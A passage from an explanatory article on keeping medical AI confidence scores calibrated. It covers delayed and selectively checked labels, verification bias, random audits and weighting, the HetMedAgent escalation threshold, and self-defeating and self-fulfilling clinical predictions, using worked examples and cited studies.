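HetMedAgent's main prediction is whether a patient will be admitted with cardiovascular disease within 180 days. Suppose the invented hospital used the same outcome and scored 20 cases a day. It would score 20 × 180 = 3,600 cases before the first 180-day period ended. After that, 20 labels would arrive each day, each for an answer given six months earlier, and 3,600 cases would always be awaiting labels.

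Updating quickly helps little when the labels are six months old. If all the scores fell in one band, MARGIN's effective memory of 25 cases would cover little more than one day's work at this hospital, so the displayed score would depend mostly on a day or two from half a year ago. A memory of 200 cases would make the score much less noisy, and the ten days it covered would add little to the six-month delay. Armstrong's main tests supplied the outcomes for each problem before the next began, so they can't show how MARGIN would cope with such a delay.

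During the first six months, the rule can only leave the scores unchanged or apply a correction fitted on older data. The software should store each score to match with its outcome later. MARGIN does this by keeping a pending record of the confidence stated for each answer, and it leaves out cases with unknown outcomes instead of counting them as failures. A hospital would also need to store the model's version. If a vendor replaced the model on day 100, outcomes for the old model would keep arriving until about day 280, and they would be poor evidence about the new one.

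Labels that arrive early can be worse than no labels. Suppose 10% of patients will be admitted within 180 days, at an even rate over the period. By day 90, the hospital has scored 1,800 patients, and about 45 have already been admitted. Nobody can yet have the label "not admitted", because no patient has completed the 180 days. If the software uses labels as they arrive, all 45 will be admissions, and it will raise everyone's predicted risk. If it counts the waiting patients as not admitted, the admission rate will be 45 out of 1,800, or 2.5%, and it will lower everyone's predicted risk. The simplest solution is to hold back every label, including the early admissions, until that patient's 180 days are over.

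Hospitals can shorten the wait by choosing an outcome that is known sooner. Using admission within 30 days would reduce the backlog to 600 cases, but the agent would be calibrating the risk of a different event. Software can also monitor the scores and the mix of patients without any outcomes. If the share of answers scored above 0.90 suddenly doubles, somebody should investigate, but nobody can calculate the correct new scores without outcomes.

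### When staff check only some answers

*Selective feedback* means that labels arrive for only some cases, in a way related to the score or to whether the answer was right. Its effect on a running tally is easy to derive. Let a be the true accuracy, r₁ the share of right answers that staff check and r₀ the share of wrong answers that they check. Out of N answers, staff check N × r₁ × a right ones and N × r₀ × (1 − a) wrong ones. The accuracy among checked answers is therefore

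observed accuracy = r₁a / (r₁a + r₀(1 − a))

Take 1,000 answers with a true accuracy of 0.80, and suppose that staff check 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones:

| | Answers | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| Wrong | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | 780 | 220 |

The agent learns 720/780, or 0.92, even though the hospital has checked more than three-quarters of the answers. This can happen without staff knowing which answers are right. Patients with a correct diagnosis may recover and return for a follow-up X-ray, while patients with a wrong one may go to another hospital when the treatment fails.

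The bias can also go the other way. If staff mostly record a verdict when something has gone wrong, so that r₁ is 0.3 and r₀ is 0.9, the agent learns 0.57. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, because the observed odds of a right answer are the true odds multiplied by r₁/r₀. In the first example, odds of 4 to 1 become 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92, and more cases would not correct this. Checking just 5% of answers would give the correct figure on average if right and wrong answers were equally likely to be checked.

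An escalation rule can then make the error permanent. If the hospital has clinicians review answers scored below 0.85, they should review all answers that are right 80% of the time, but they review none of them once the agent displays a score of 0.92. If those reviews were the main source of labels, the system receives few new labels and the score stays too high.

Choosing which answers to check by score alone does less harm to calibration. Staff can check more answers scored 0.60 than 0.90, and the measured accuracy at each score will still be correct on average, as long as they check right and wrong answers at that score equally often. Selection by score does more harm when a band covers a wide range of scores. If staff check only answers scored in the 0.70s, MARGIN also applies the resulting correction to answers scored 0.95, because they share a band.

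Corbin and colleagues separated these effects in simulations with 10,000 artificial cases and a perfectly calibrated model. The model identified 75% of positive cases, a true sensitivity of 0.75. Measured sensitivity fell to 0.63 when labels came mainly from difficult cases and rose to 0.85 when they came mainly from easy ones. When the chance of a label depended on the outcome itself, measured sensitivity stayed at 0.75 but measured calibration was wrong. A hospital that monitored only sensitivity and specificity would therefore have missed this last kind of selection, which does the most harm to a calibration agent.

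### MARGIN with most outcomes withheld

Armstrong repeated the change-of-task experiments with selective feedback. MARGIN still received every outcome for the first set of problems, but for each problem in the second set it received only the outcome for the model with the highest corrected confidence. Armstrong withheld the other outcomes from MARGIN and used them to measure the calibration of all nine models.

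| Change of task | ECE, all outcomes | ECE, chosen model's outcomes only | Increase (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval to BigCodeBench (programming) | 13.0 | 46.5 | 33.5 (29.8 to 34.1) |
| MBPP to BigCodeBench (programming) | 11.9 | 41.8 | 29.9 (26.0 to 30.5) |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 2.9 | 9.1 | 6.2 (3.7 to 7.3) |
| GSM8K to MATH (mathematics) | 3.5 | 9.2 | 5.7 (0.2 to 7.2) |

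Withholding outcomes did the most damage where the new problems were much harder than the old ones. MARGIN rarely chose some of the models, so their records still reflected the easy problems and their scores stayed far too high. When the problems stayed the same but the tests became stricter, withholding outcomes made no clear difference. It also worsened the calibration of the other update rules. On the first programming change, the ECE of online Platt scaling rose from 15.3 to 55.5.

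The comparison doesn't separate the effect of a biased choice of outcomes from the effect of having fewer of them, because MARGIN lost about eight in every nine labels. Withholding the same number at random would have separated the two. A hospital with a single model also wouldn't have eight neglected models. The nearest equivalent would be a type of case that rarely gets a label, such as patients whom doctors send home without further tests.

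### The same problem in medicine and in court

Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, and Schubert and colleagues cite papers on it from as early as 1978. Doctors are more likely to order a definitive test after a positive result on a simpler one. Many patients with a false negative therefore never get the definitive test, so the simpler test appears to miss fewer cases than it does. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out patients who didn't get the definitive test makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

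Giving the remaining patients a different check doesn't necessarily solve this. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 had angiography, the definitive test, and the researchers relied on later follow-up for the other 74. If a calibration agent mixed labels from two such checks, part of any difference between high and low scores could come from the difference in checks.

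In machine learning, Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the *selective-labels problem* in 2017, with bail decisions as their main example. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model that learns from the remaining cases estimates how likely an event is for a person about whom a human has already made a particular judgement, rather than for any given person.

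Schubert and colleagues found a medical case in which this reversed a useful ranking. They trained three models to read heart tracings from an emergency department, using only patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive test of the coronary arteries. Among these patients, the models predicted a later stent or bypass with an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770. Among 65,854 visits that led to neither this test nor a stress test, the models predicted major cardiovascular events within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

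They attribute this to how doctors decide who gets the invasive test. A patient with an alarming tracing may get it for that reason alone, but a patient with a normal tracing usually gets it only if something else is worrying, such as the symptoms or a blood result. Normal tracings can therefore appear dangerous among tested patients. The clearest example was a model trained to detect unstable angina, which may leave the tracing normal. Among untested patients, events occurred in 34.3% of the tenth with the lowest scores and 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores.

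The two groups of patients had different outcomes, so the drop in AUROC doesn't reflect selection alone. But three other models, trained to detect kinds of heart attack that show more clearly on a tracing, predicted the same 30-day events in untested patients with an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709, so the tracings did contain useful information about those events. On labels from the tested patients, the models whose AUROC dropped would have appeared to rank patients reasonably well, and no adjustment a calibration agent learned from those labels would have revealed the reversal in the untested patients.

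### Random audits and weighting

The most direct remedy is to pick some of the unchecked cases at random and check them. In the example with 1,000 answers, 220 are unchecked. Suppose that staff audit a random quarter of them, or 55 cases, and find about 20 right and 35 wrong. Each audited case stands for four, so the audit represents 80 right answers and 140 wrong ones. Adding the 720 right answers that staff had already found gives

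(720 + 4 × 20) / 1,000 = 0.80

which is the true accuracy. The luck of the draw gives this estimate a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Auditing only 11 cases would raise it to about 3 points.

Weighting each checked case by the inverse of its chance of being checked is called *inverse-probability weighting*. It works well here because the hospital set that chance itself. Without an audit, analysts have to estimate the chance from the records, and the weighting may then make no difference. If the 1,000 cases look alike in the records, the best estimate is that each had a 78% chance of being checked. Every checked case then counts as 1/0.78, or 1.28, and the weighted accuracy is still 0.92.

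Weighting with estimated chances therefore rests on two assumptions. The first, which statisticians call *missing at random*, is that among cases with the same recorded information, checked and unchecked cases have the same outcomes on average. This can hold when the decision to check depends only on a test result in the record, as *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* explains. It fails if a doctor also reacts to something unrecorded, such as how ill the patient looks. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weights based only on the information available to the model did not prevent the reversed ranking, but including the doctors' additional information did.

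The second assumption is that every kind of case has some chance of being checked, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calls strict overlap. If doctors never scan young patients with a low score, there are no checked patients of that kind to give extra weight to. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that this assumption is often unreasonable, because experts who agree with each other leave some kinds of case without any labels.

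Even when both assumptions hold, rare errors make the result unstable. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, varied the number of false negatives in one simulated dataset from 0 to 4, and the corrected area under the curve ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. Large weights are also hard to combine with rules that update after every case. If MARGIN multiplied its step of 0.04 by a weight of 20, a single audited case would move the average 80% of the way to that case's outcome. Weighted labels work better with rules that update in batches.

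Corbin and colleagues show how a hospital could build the random element into the software. They trained models on Stanford hospital records to flag blood tests whose results were easy to predict, so that doctors could skip them. Skipped tests produce no labels, which leaves only the tests that are harder to predict. In a simulated deployment, the observed AUROC was up to 20% below the true value, an error that could lead a hospital to switch off a model that worked. They corrected for this by withholding a known share of the alerts at random. If the share is 5%, each withheld alert counts as 20, and the weighted estimate recovers the true AUROC. For a confidence score, a hospital could similarly send a random 5% of high-scoring answers to a clinician anyway.

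Screening studies with real patients already use random checks. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, every child who screened positive for rheumatic heart disease had a confirmatory heart scan, as did a random sample of those who screened negative. At least two members of an expert panel read each scan without knowing the screening result. The cervical study in India also used weighting. Researchers weighted the 670 women with biopsy results to represent first the 781 who came for an examination and then all 2,331 women in the analysis. The first step assumes that women who refused a biopsy had the same disease rates as women with the same test results who accepted one.

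Unlike heart scans, many definitive tests can cause harm. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* points out that giving everyone an invasive or expensive test can be unethical or impractical. A hospital can't put catheters into the hearts of randomly chosen healthy people to improve its labels. It could instead ask clinicians to review records or telephone patients after 30 days, although these checks miss some errors. Treatment decisions can also make an outcome impossible to observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological prognosis, therefore used experts' estimates of what would otherwise have happened, and acknowledged that these were imperfect guesses.

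### Clinician agreement as the label

A clinician's verdict arrives the same day, and it takes little extra work if the clinician is already reviewing the case. HetMedAgent, which Wang and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is designed to use such verdicts to decide how many later cases a clinician will review. One specialist model processes heart ultrasound reports, another processes heart tracings, and a general language model combines their findings with the patient's history.

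The system calculates an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. In the experiments, this was the plain average of three quantities: how unsure the more confident specialist model was, how far the two models' findings differed in meaning, and how poorly the steps of the written reasoning fitted together. A case goes to a clinician if the score exceeds a threshold, which starts at 0.5. After each of these reviews, the threshold changes:

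new threshold = old threshold + 0.001 × (1 − 2m)

where m is 1 if the clinician changed the answer and 0 if not. An accepted answer raises the threshold by 0.001, so fewer later cases go to review, and a changed answer lowers it by the same amount. If clinicians change a share p of the escalated answers, the average movement per escalated case is 0.001 × (1 − 2p). The threshold therefore tends to rise whenever p is below one half. If clinicians changed 40% of the answers, 1,000 escalated cases would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, although an error rate of 40% is hardly a reason to review less.

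Suppose that 30% of answers with an uncertainty between 0.5 and 0.6 are wrong, and 50% of those above 0.6. The threshold would rise to about 0.6 and stay near there, because clinicians would then be changing half of the answers they saw. Answers between 0.5 and 0.6 would skip this review even though 30% of them were wrong. If clinicians never changed as many as half, the threshold would rise until no case exceeded it, and without further reviews it could not come down again.

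Errors in cases below the threshold don't change the threshold, because the update rule runs only after a case is escalated. The treating clinician can still reject HetMedAgent's unescalated recommendations, but the formula doesn't use those rejections. This is an extreme form of selective feedback, since unescalated cases never receive a label. A random audit of these cases could supply the missing labels, but the formula would have to change to use them.

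Severity doesn't enter the formula either. Correcting a small mistake in the expected length of stay lowers the threshold by 0.001, and so does catching a missed heart failure diagnosis. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest multiplying the threshold by a factor that depends on severity. A clinician's agreement is also weaker evidence than an outcome, since the clinician may share the system's mistake or approve answers out of habit.

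The researchers tested the rule on 613 past cases from 514 patients, mostly at one institution, in random order. The system escalated 114 cases (18.6%) with the threshold fixed at 0.5 and 97 (15.8%) with the adaptive threshold. No clinicians took part. The researchers used the correct answers as simulated feedback, including whether the patient was admitted in the following 180 days. A clinician reviewing the case on the day couldn't have known that, so the simulated feedback was more accurate and much earlier than any real feedback would be.

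Their main measure of success was the F1 score of unescalated cases divided by the F1 score of escalated cases before correction. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that were correct with the share of actual positives that the system found. The average ratio over three tasks rose from 1.468 with the fixed threshold to 1.679 with the adaptive one, which they interpret as better identification of borderline cases.

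The ratio can rise just because the escalated cases have become harder. Using accuracy instead of F1 for simplicity, suppose that 450 of 500 unescalated answers are right (90%) and 60 of 100 escalated ones are right (60%), a ratio of 1.50. If the threshold is then raised so that the 20 least uncertain escalated cases, 16 of them right, no longer go to a clinician, the unescalated group has 466 right answers out of 520 (89.6%) and the escalated group has 44 out of 80 (55%). The ratio rises to 1.63, although the unescalated answers are slightly less accurate and four more wrong ones go unreviewed.

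The published figures suggest that much the same happened in the test. With the adaptive threshold, the average F1 was 0.83 for unescalated cases and 0.50 for escalated ones. Without escalation, the F1 for all cases was 0.773. If F1 scores averaged in proportion to the number of cases, which is only roughly true, the fixed threshold's ratio of 1.468 would correspond to about 0.82 for unescalated cases and 0.56 for escalated ones. On that estimate, nearly all of the improvement in the ratio came from a lower F1 among escalated cases. A hospital would learn more from the number of wrong answers that no clinician reviewed, which can rise while the ratio improves.

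## When acting on the score changes the outcome

An update rule can adjust scores wrongly even when the labels are complete, prompt and correct, because doctors act on the score before the outcome occurs. If the score is a risk estimate, their treatment may prevent the event that the software would have counted.

### A thousand patients at 40% risk

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 similar patients each quarter, and 40% of them will have a serious event within a month without treatment. A preventive treatment halves that risk but has side effects, so doctors give it only when the displayed risk is above 30%. The score starts at 40%, which is correct for untreated patients. All 1,000 patients therefore get the treatment, and 200 of them have a serious event.

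A calibration agent compares the score of 0.40 with 200 events in 1,000 patients and lowers the score to 0.20. That is below the threshold, so doctors stop the treatment, and 400 patients have the event. The agent then raises the score back to 0.40, and the cycle repeats.

| Quarter | Updated score | Treatment | Events | Events with the score frozen at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | yes | 200 | 200 |
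| 2 | 0.20 | no | 400 | 200 |
| 3 | 0.40 | yes | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 0.20 | no | 400 | 200 |
| Total | | | 1,200 | 800 |

Updating the score causes 400 extra events in a year without improving calibration. The frozen score is 20 percentage points too high every quarter, while the updated score alternates between 20 points too high and 20 points too low.

The harm is harder to detect with a more cautious update rule. If the agent moves the score in small steps, as MARGIN does, and outcomes arrive quickly, the score falls gradually from 0.40 to 0.30. Treatment then stops, events become more common and the score rises again. It ends up staying near 0.30, with doctors treating about half of the patients and about 300 events per 1,000. An analyst would therefore find the score almost perfectly calibrated, even though 100 more patients per quarter have the event than with the frozen score.

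The agent's arithmetic is correct, but it uses the wrong risk. The hospital chose its threshold for the risk without treatment, which is 40%, but the agent applies it to the 20% risk with treatment.

In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) describe how clinicians' responses to a prediction can change how often the outcome occurs. A prediction is *self-defeating* when the response to it prevents the predicted outcome. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the more often this treatment keeps blood pressure from falling, the more the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

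More monitoring doesn't necessarily help. Jenkins and colleagues, who favour continuous updating, cite Lenert's paper in support of constant surveillance. But in the example above, feeding the results back into the score stops the treatment.

### Scores that settle on their own effect

Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it predicts. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed what happens when a hospital repeatedly replaces a risk score with one fitted only to the latest outcomes. Their mathematical model assumes that a higher score leads to more treatment, each round involves new patients, and the underlying risk stays the same. The main analysis also assumes that each new score estimates the latest event rate perfectly.

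Under these assumptions, there is exactly one score that correctly predicts its own effect. Repeated updating may or may not reach it. Suppose that, instead of using a threshold, the doctors treat the thousand patients more intensively the higher the score. A score of 0.40 leads them to halve the risk, a score of 0.20 leads them to cut it by a quarter, and so on in proportion:

next score = 0.40 × (1 − 1.25 × current score)

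The score goes from 0.40 to 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.275, and settles at a balance point of 0.267. The swings shrink because a one-point change in the score moves the event rate by only half a point in the other direction. Liley and colleagues prove that if the event rate near the balance point moved by a point or more for each one-point change in the score, the score would tend towards a permanent swing between two values. A treatment threshold has a similar effect, because crossing it changes the event rate all at once.

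A score that settles isn't necessarily a good one. Liley and colleagues describe how Perdomo's paper separates *stability*, where the score is the best prediction given the effect it is already having, from *performative optimality*, where no other score would predict better once its own effect is counted. The difference shows up in the graded example, with the Brier score as the measure of prediction:

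| Displayed score | How the hospital gets there | Events per 1,000 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.267 | repeated updating (stable) | 267 | 0.196 |
| 0.325 | choosing the lowest Brier score (optimal) | 238 | 0.189 |
| 0.400 | never updating | 200 | 0.200 |

The frozen score has the worst Brier score but the fewest events. It also leads to the most treatment, so it would not be the best choice if the treatment were scarce or very harmful. Liley and colleagues define the goal as the fewest events within a fixed treatment budget, and show that repeated updating doesn't generally achieve this even when the score settles. They also show that using a better method to fit the model can make it perform worse in use.

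In one example, a drug raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors take patients off the drug because of their high risk scores, and admissions fall. If analysts then fit a new score using the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions, the drug will look safer than it is.

These are theoretical results. Vaid and colleagues (2023) came closer to practice by simulating the use of models on the records of 130,000 critical care admissions. The admissions came from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the main results:

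| What the simulated hospital did | Loss |
|---|---|
| Used a mortality model, then retrained it once | 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Used a kidney injury model, then built a new mortality model | 8% to 15% of the mortality model's specificity |
| Used both models at the same time | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the model does not flag. If these are relative losses, one round of retraining would lower a specificity of 0.80 to between 0.73 and 0.49. Among 900 patients who were going to survive, false alarms would rise from 180 to between 245 and 461.

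The second and third rows matter for any hospital that runs more than one model. Preventing a patient's kidney injury may also prevent a death that would have followed, so acting on one model's predictions changes the outcomes that another model learns from. A calibration agent attached to the mortality model would record fewer deaths but have no information about why. Vaid and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals track which patients' care a model has influenced. Their results depend on how the simulated doctors responded to predictions, and real doctors may ignore many such predictions.

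### Predictions that bring about the outcome

In the examples so far, patients with a high predicted risk received more treatment, so a score that fell too low eventually led to enough events to push it back up. This correction disappears when doctors withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis.

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical example, a hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as do similar patients. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts 0% survival. The prediction is *self-fulfilling*, and more updating makes it look more certain. Even if ECMO later improved enough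 to save a quarter of such patients, the hospital would have no records of treated patients to show it.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. For example, a patient who would have died even with ECMO may instead die because doctors withheld it based on a prediction. In the records, this death looks the same as the death of a patient ECMO would have saved, so doctors can't learn from the records who would have survived with treatment.

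Doctors use some scores to limit treatment. According to van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile. In their main example, which is hypothetical, a hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer starts to give it only to those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited no longer receive it.

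A hypothetical example shows how this can look like success. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive for six months with radiotherapy and 30 without it.

| | Before the score | After the score |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
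| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, even though twenty more patients die. Using only simulated data, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in which the AUROC rose by more than 0.1, although the treatment was beneficial on average.

They also worked out when a change in AUROC indicates harm. Their proof assumes a yes-or-no treatment, two groups of patients whose mix stays the same, and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one.

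| Whom doctors treat under the score | Whom they treated before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | everyone | harm | benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | no one | benefit | harm |
| Patients at high risk | everyone | benefit | harm |
| Patients at high risk | no one | harm | benefit |

This is because only one group's treatment changes. In the radiotherapy example, patients with a good outlook get the same treatment as before, so the gap between the groups can widen only if the other patients do worse. In practice, hospitals rarely treated everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking models that hospitals have already introduced without a proper trial.

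Here, the problem is easier to see in calibration than in discrimination, at least at first. The original model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changed no treatment that affected outcomes. A gap between predicted and observed survival that appears after launch can therefore be evidence that the score has changed patients' outcomes, for better or worse. A calibration agent would lower the prediction to 30%, which would restore calibration and remove that evidence while the hospital continued to withhold radiotherapy from the wrong patients.

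### Confidence in a diagnosis

When a confidence score is attached to a diagnosis, the doctor's action mainly changes whether anyone finds out if the diagnosis was right. Antibiotics can't change whether the woman in the emergency department had pneumonia when she arrived. But if the screen shows "pneumonia, 0.90", her doctor may not order the heart scan, and the record will continue to give pneumonia as the diagnosis. Treatment can also make a wrong diagnosis look right, since a patient with a viral infection may recover while taking antibiotics that did nothing.

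This kind of loop can amplify an error at every update. Suppose that 80% of the system's answers are right, and that staff record an answer as wrong only if a further test contradicts it. Doctors order the test for half of the patients at a score of 0.80, a quarter at 0.90, and an eighth at 0.95. At 0.80, the tests find half of the wrong answers, so the recorded accuracy is 90% and the score rises to 0.90. Doctors then test less, the recorded accuracy rises to 95%, and the score rises to 0.95. If testing keeps falling in this way, the distance between the score and 1 halves at each update. After five updates the screen shows 0.99, although one in five answers is still wrong.

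This happens because a higher score makes mistakes less likely to be found, and the assumed testing habits determine how fast it happens. Random audits can correct this selective feedback. They would not solve the problem of the thousand patients, because those patients' outcomes were all known and correctly recorded.

Some systems produce both kinds of number. HetMedAgent's prediction that a patient will be admitted within 180 days is a risk estimate, because good treatment may prevent the admission. Its designers may call the model "wrong" when a patient stays out of hospital because the doctor acted on the prediction. Before turning on a calibration agent, a hospital has to decide for each output whether acting on it could change the outcome.

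### Estimating the risk without treatment

One remedy is to include the treatment in the calculation. If treated and untreated patients are otherwise alike,

observed risk = untreated risk × (1 − share treated × effectiveness)

where effectiveness is the share of events that the treatment prevents. Suppose that doctors treat 60% of the patients with a treatment that prevents half of events, and 28% of all the patients have the event. The untreated risk is 0.28/(1 − 0.6 × 0.5), or 0.40, so the original score was right. But if the treatment prevents only 30% of events at this hospital, the same records imply an untreated risk of 0.34. The correction is only as good as the estimate of effectiveness, which may come from a trial in different patients.

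*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* uses similar quantities to study how treatment affects the measured accuracy of a deployed model. It ranks four situations by how hard it is to detect that the model has really become worse. Detection is easiest when a new treatment is introduced together with the model. It is harder when the model promotes a treatment that some patients were already getting, and harder still when some of those patients stop getting it. It is hardest when patients also get treatment for other reasons, such as a new standard of care or alerts from another AI system.

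The formula also fails if doctors treat the sickest patients first, because treated patients then have more events than untreated ones for reasons unrelated to the treatment. *Prediction under intervention* accounts for this by estimating each patient's outcome under a specified treatment, adjusting for the characteristics that influenced the doctor's choice. Balcarcel and colleagues say that such models ideally need data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, these models, like inverse-probability weighting, can be biased if doctors acted on something that nobody recorded.

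Estimating risk with treatment as well as without it takes extra work, but it gives doctors more useful information. Two patients may both have a 40% risk without treatment, while treatment would lower one patient's risk to 20% and the other's only to 38%. A perfectly calibrated estimate of untreated risk would be the same for both, so doctors couldn't use it to tell which patient would benefit more.

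A simpler option is to keep a score that developers fitted before the treatment was in use, like the frozen 0.40. But then the hospital can't tell when the untreated risk changes. If 20% of treated patients have the event, the treatment may have halved a 40% risk, or the untreated risk may have dropped to 20% and the treatment may be doing nothing. Liley and colleagues note that data from earlier versions of a model don't easily separate these explanations, and that separating them generally requires observing each patient more often.

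*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whose doctors either had no AI prediction or treated them despite a poor one. Both methods reduce the amount of data, and when every doctor follows the score, as in the example of the thousand patients, no uninfluenced outcomes remain. Doctors who ignore a poor prediction may also have good reasons, such as an unusually fit patient, so their patients may do better than others with the same score.

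Liley and colleagues propose another approach, in a section of their paper that did not go through peer review. The hospital keeps the old score and uses the new one alongside it. In the example, doctors would continue to treat because of the 0.40 and read the 0.20 as the risk remaining after that treatment, so treatment would no longer stop and start. But each new score can prompt further treatment, which pushes everyone towards the same level of risk and may cost far more than the hospital can afford.

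Ordinary updating avoids this problem if nobody uses the score to choose treatment. Liley and colleagues give the example of surgeons using EuroSCORE II to tell patients about their prognosis, not to decide whether to operate. However, most of the reason for predicting a preventable event is to choose treatment that might prevent it.

### Patients whose doctors don't see the score

A hospital can also measure the effect directly by hiding the score for a randomly chosen group. Suppose it does this for 100 of the 1,000 patients each quarter, and doctors treat none of those 100 without the score. About 40 of them have the event, compared with 20 if they had been treated. The hospital then has 220 events per quarter, which is 20 more than with the frozen score but 80 fewer than the average of 300 with the agent that switches treatment on and off.

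The estimate from such a small group is imprecise. Its standard error is √(0.40 × 0.60/100), or about 0.05, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.30 to 0.50. One quarter of data is barely enough to show that the untreated risk is above the treatment threshold. Combining four quarters would halve the standard error but slow the response to any real change.

Hiding the score also doesn't stop doctors from treating patients. If they would treat half of these patients on their own judgement, chosen more or less at random, 30% of the hidden group would have the event. An agent that used this figure as the untreated risk would set the score at 0.30, and patients whose scores are shown would no longer be treated. The event rate in the hidden group is the risk under usual care, which equals the untreated risk only if usual care doesn't include the treatment.

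Random assignment makes it possible to correct for this. In the group with the score, doctors treated everyone and 20% had the event. In the group without it, they treated half and 30% had the event. Treating an additional 50% of patients therefore went with a 10-point drop in the event rate, which suggests that treating everyone instead of no one would lower the rate by 20 points. Adding those 20 points to the 20% rate under full treatment gives an untreated risk of 40%. The calculation assumes that displaying the score affects patients only through this treatment, and that the treatment helps patients equally whether or not doctors would have treated them without the score. With 100 patients in the hidden group, the standard error would be about 9 percentage points, so the hospital would need data from many more patients.

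Randomising individual patients has a practical weakness, because a doctor who sees the score for some patients may start to treat similar patients differently. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to randomise caregivers, giving only some of them access to the model, and compare their patients' outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same design with whole units or hospitals. It can show whether using the score helps patients, which calibration can't. They warn that such trials are costly and can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date, so the design doesn't suit a score that changes every week.

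Whether it is ethical to withhold a score depends mostly on what the hospital already knows about its effect. If no trial has shown that the score helps, patients in the unexposed group receive the same care that everyone received before, and the radiotherapy example shows that they could fare better than the exposed group. Withholding an unproven score therefore seems acceptable, provided that doctors remain free to order any test or treatment. Withholding it is much harder to justify once good evidence shows that it prevents deaths. Liley and colleagues acknowledge that patients in the unexposed group lose any benefit the score brings, which in the example means 20 avoidable events each quarter.

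A hospital could reduce the harm from hiding scores by hiding them only for patients close to the treatment threshold. If the threshold is well chosen, the benefits and harms of treatment are about equal there, so a patient loses little whichever way the doctor decides. These are also the patients for whom a small error in the score would change the decision. But this approach works only if the score is already roughly right. If it has drifted by 20 points, some patients who appear to be at the threshold will have an untreated risk of 50%, and going without treatment would harm them much more.

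## What good calibration leaves unproven

A hospital's displayed confidence scores may match the observed frequencies exactly and still be no help to a doctor deciding about one patient. This can happen even if the calibration agent learns from complete, correct outcomes that the scores did not influence.

### The same 10% for every patient

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will have a serious event. A system that displays a risk of 0.10 for all of them is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score looks good too. The 100 patients with the event contribute 0.81 each and the other 900 contribute 0.01 each, which makes 90 in total, or 0.09 per patient. Splitting the score into parts shows what is wrong with it:

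Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the mean squared gap between each displayed score and the event rate among the patients who got that score, so zero means perfect calibration. *Resolution* is the mean squared distance between those event rates and the overall rate, and it grows as the scores sort patients better. *Uncertainty* is the overall rate times one minus that rate, here 0.10 × 0.90, and no system can change it. Three systems for the same 1,000 patients compare as follows:

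| Displayed risk | Events in each group | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 for everyone | 100 of 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.090 |
| 0.40 for 200 patients, 0.025 for 800 | 80 of 200, 20 of 800 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
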